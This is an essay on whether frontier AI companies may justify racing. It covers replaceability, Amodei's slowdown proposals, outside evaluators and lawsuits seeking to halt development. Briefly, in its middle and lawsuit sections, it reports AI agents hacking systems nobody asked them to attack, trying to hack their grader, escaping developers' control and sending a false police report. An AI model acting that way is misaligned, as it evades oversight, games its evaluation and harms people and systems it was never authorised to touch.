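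The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a closer case in 1973. George, a chemist who badly needs work, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he declines, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with more zeal. Williams thought that a theory concerned only with results would imply that George should take the job, and would leave out the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves. George at least has a good argument about results, because his taking the job would slow the research, whereas a company that joins the AI race as a leader probably speeds it up.

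Courts have considered this defence in climate cases. In 2021 a district court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut the emissions linked to its business by 45% by 2030. Shell argued that competitors would sell the fuel instead, but the court held that this did not remove Shell's share of responsibility. An appeals court overturned the order in 2024, partly because it doubted the order would work if other companies took over the trade Shell gave up, but it still held that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions.

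### When every company says it

The defence that one company's actions make no difference gets stranger when every company uses it. Derek Parfit imagined two people who shoot a man at the same moment, each with a shot that would have killed him by itself. The man would have died even if one of them had not fired. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the outcome would have been the same without it.

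Suppose five companies are racing and the race carries a 30% risk of catastrophe. If any one of them left, the others would fill most of the gap and the risk would fall to 29%. If all five left, it would fall to 2%. Each company can truthfully say that it accounts for only one percentage point, but the race adds 28. Adding up the companies' individual contributions gives only five points, which leaves out 23 points of risk that they could remove by leaving together. A company that defends its participation by saying others would replace it therefore ought to be working hard for a joint way out, for example by supporting laws that would bind it as well as its rivals.

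The heads of several companies say they would rather slow down. Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace on 12 September, four days after Coxon's post. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed with him that day. Their statements make it harder to insist that others will race regardless, though the executives gave up very little by making them.

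Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued the companies, arguing that agreeing to slow down broke antitrust law and would leave customers with less for their money. They accept that each company may slow down on its own. Amodei had anticipated this problem and asked the American government to mediate such talks "or at least enable" them. A law requiring every company to slow down would largely avoid the antitrust problem, since obeying a law is not a private agreement.

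### What would show that the claim is true

How quickly rivals would replace a company depends partly on how far behind they are. In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If he is right, one company's leaving would probably not stop powerful AI from arriving, but it might delay it by a few months. Even that delay would have some value, since Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

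A small gap between the leading AI company and its rivals doesn't show how quickly the rivals would progress without a leader, because the leader may be speeding them up. AI companies copy one another's methods, and one company's success helps its rivals raise money.

Watching how rivals respond when one company pauses would give better evidence about the replaceability claim. OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August, and Anthropic has put off its next big training run until January. The claim would gain support if rivals trained faster and took the company's customers and staff, and lose support if they slowed down too. A company could make this a fair test by writing down its prediction before it pauses.

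Someone outside the company should judge the results. Coxon told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help justify pushing ahead. This is one person's impression, from only four months at Anthropic. But a belief that a company uses to justify not stopping needs more outside checking than most.

### What the companies concede and offer

Amodei does not claim that anyone authorised him to take these decisions. In a television interview broadcast in November 2025, he said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with leaving them to a few companies and a few people. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, recounts that the interviewer then asked who had elected him and Altman. "No one," he replied. "Honestly, no one." A critic would give the same answer to Lazar's question about who has the right to govern.

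His proposals have become stricter over time. In June he argued that AI would soon be too powerful to entrust fully to companies or to governments. He wanted outsiders to test models, as they do new aircraft, and a government to be able to block a model's release. He also cited Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. The trust may restrain Anthropic, but the public does not choose its members.

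By September he wanted to slow the improvement of the models themselves. One of his reasons was an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier AI company would let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
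2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with their governments' help.
3. Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it.

Anthropic has since let in evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Under terms it announced in October, Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

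In November Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model better from theft and to improve its alignment. He also proposed that governments should be able to block risky training as well as releases.

The delay probably gains less time than it seems to. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because the company's other research continues. This estimate doesn't include the benefit of better security, which may matter more. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new model for AI research. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days for all companies, which Amodei wants the government to impose, would delay it by about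 two months.

### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Amodei is not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Karpf's main objection is that the AI industry should not police itself or shape the rules that bind it. He thinks that every part of the September plan benefits Anthropic, and that the company would drop any part that hindered it.

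Karpf is especially doubtful about the evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government forces them to, under threat of large fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator who earned a fifth as much for similar work would eventually apply for one. Karpf expects the arrangement to end up like Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accountants who approved the energy company's books before it collapsed in 2001.

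Karpf is less fair when he says that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. Three months earlier, Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to block releases, and the September plan urged governments to require evaluators at every frontier company. But the objection to voluntary promises still holds, and Anthropic's own conduct is the best evidence for it. Anthropic promised to stop if it could not control the risks, then withdrew the promise when competition made it hard to keep, and it could withdraw the evaluators' access too.

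The evaluators are still worth having in the meantime. Someone who can see a company's unreleased models and publish without the company's approval can tell the public things people would not otherwise learn, but can't stop anything. A government could give evaluators that power by making their access a legal condition of training, paying them from a levy on all the companies, and barring them from joining those companies for a few years afterwards.

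Other critics object to the talk of extinction itself. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) argues that it gives executives a convenient way to avoid addressing the harms their technology already causes. Lennard finds the timing suspicious because the warnings came as opposition was growing to data centres and to AI in classrooms.

This is mainly an argument about where people direct their attention, and it doesn't show that the danger is small. Even so, if the companies' warnings are hype, they can't defend their work by saying that a careful company needs to reach superintelligence first. If the warnings are sincere, the companies have to explain what entitles them to continue. People who care about present harms and people who fear extinction can also want the same remedies. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit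 Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that eight American states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. The states want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving AI unless the company can ensure that the AI shares human values.

### The November lawsuit

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing more advanced models. They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. The law is unusually broad because plaintiffs can use it to enforce other laws. A judge can order a business to stop a practice but cannot award damages. Private plaintiffs have to show that the practice has cost them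 money or property, which may be difficult for nonprofits whose main complaint is about a danger to everyone.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups call unlawful:

- having AI systems improve themselves recursively, with each generation building the next
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
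- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an old legal concept that covers, for example, a factory whose fumes drift across a town. Hacking is the easiest part of the case to recognise as an ordinary legal wrong. A judge could accept that part without ruling that superintelligence research is itself unlawful.

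The groups rely on recent incidents and the companies' own statements as evidence. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* begins with the escape of hundreds of OpenAI's agents in July, which OpenAI did not discover for days. It then alleges that AI agents gained access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. It quotes Altman predicting in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". It also cites a document that Anthropic filed that week for its stock market listing, in which the company warned that an AI catastrophe could do so much harm that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover it.

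The groups want a court order against developing or deploying more capable AI systems. The order would also bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled. Florida's narrower request to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight was also pending.

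The legal case against the AI companies is stronger than the cases against the particle colliders. An American court dismissed the fear about the Large Hadron Collider as speculative, but the people running the AI projects have stated the odds of catastrophe themselves, and some of their systems have already escaped. The court also has jurisdiction over the companies, which it did not have over CERN.

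The companies have good answers, though. The executives were estimating what AI in general might do, not what any one defendant's next model would do. A San Francisco court's order would not bind Chinese developers, so the companies could argue, as Shell did, that others would take their place. The suit might also lead executives to keep their estimates private, since the frankest companies have given the plaintiffs the most to quote. A legislature could prevent that by requiring every frontier company to publish its estimates.

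### One decision, test by test

Suppose Anthropic starts pretraining its next model in January 2027, when the delay is due to end. Anthropic has explained itself more fully than most of its rivals, so its decision is one of the easier ones to examine. It can also stop partway through, unlike someone who attempts a pivotal act.

Amodei's 25% is his estimate that the future of AI will go "really, really badly", and Hubinger's figure of more than 10% covers everyone's AI over ten years. Neither measures how much risk a particular training run would add. Supporting a decision to train a model requires estimates of both the risk if Anthropic trains it and the risk if it doesn't. People dispute the difference between the two, and Anthropic should not be the only judge of it, because the company could be worth $2 trillion when it sells its shares. It could publish both estimates, let METR publish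 its own, and name in advance a result that would make it stop training.

The people exposed also have a claim not to be put at risk. If the run raised everyone's risk of death by one in 1,000, that increase would be ten times higher than almost any limit proposed for deadly risks, and it would mean eight million expected deaths. Anthropic would reply that the run lowers the total risk by keeping a careful company at the front. If that is true, its case is much stronger, but it gets less credit for rescuing people from a race it helped to speed up. It has also told investors that the harm may be uninsurable, so it can't promise compensation. It could, however, limit the combined risk of all its future models and stop when it reaches that limit.

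Whether anyone could reasonably object to January depends on the alternatives. Someone with an incurable disease can object to a longer wait, as Amodei's father might have done, and the bus driver in Lima can object to a shorter one. The strength of their complaints depends on what a delay would achieve. Amodei thinks a year or two could make a great difference, while Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. On either view, six weeks looks too short, unless waiting longer would only let someone worse take the lead. Anthropic could address that worry by telling the American government how much longer it would wait if its rivals had to wait too.

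Anthropic's decision fails the test of consent, as any company's would. The company can't fix this by trying harder, so it needs some other source of permission.

It doesn't have authority either, as Amodei has said. No federal law regulates AI models, so the training may well be legal, but Congress has not considered the risk of extinction and voted to accept it. Without waiting for Congress, Anthropic could follow the rule it wants passed by promising not to start training if a named public agency objects. This would give Americans some say through their government but the bus driver none, though she would benefit if the agency objected.

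Anthropic is doing better at seeking permission than the physicists at Los Alamos did, since it has told the public about the danger and let in outsiders who can publish what they find. But it still chooses those outsiders and decides how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic could help pay for a citizens' assembly to set that limit, provided the company had no part in choosing the members or their questions. An assembly would take about a year, which is too long for the January model but possibly soon enough for the next one.

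Anthropic also cannot claim an emergency. It chose the date itself, and Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. The danger it points to is a group of rivals a few months behind, several of whom say they would like to slow down too. If one of them were about to release something lethal, starting a training run that takes months would not stop it, but warning governments might. Anthropic could prepare for such a case by agreeing now with governments and the other companies on who may order a shutdown, and on what evidence.
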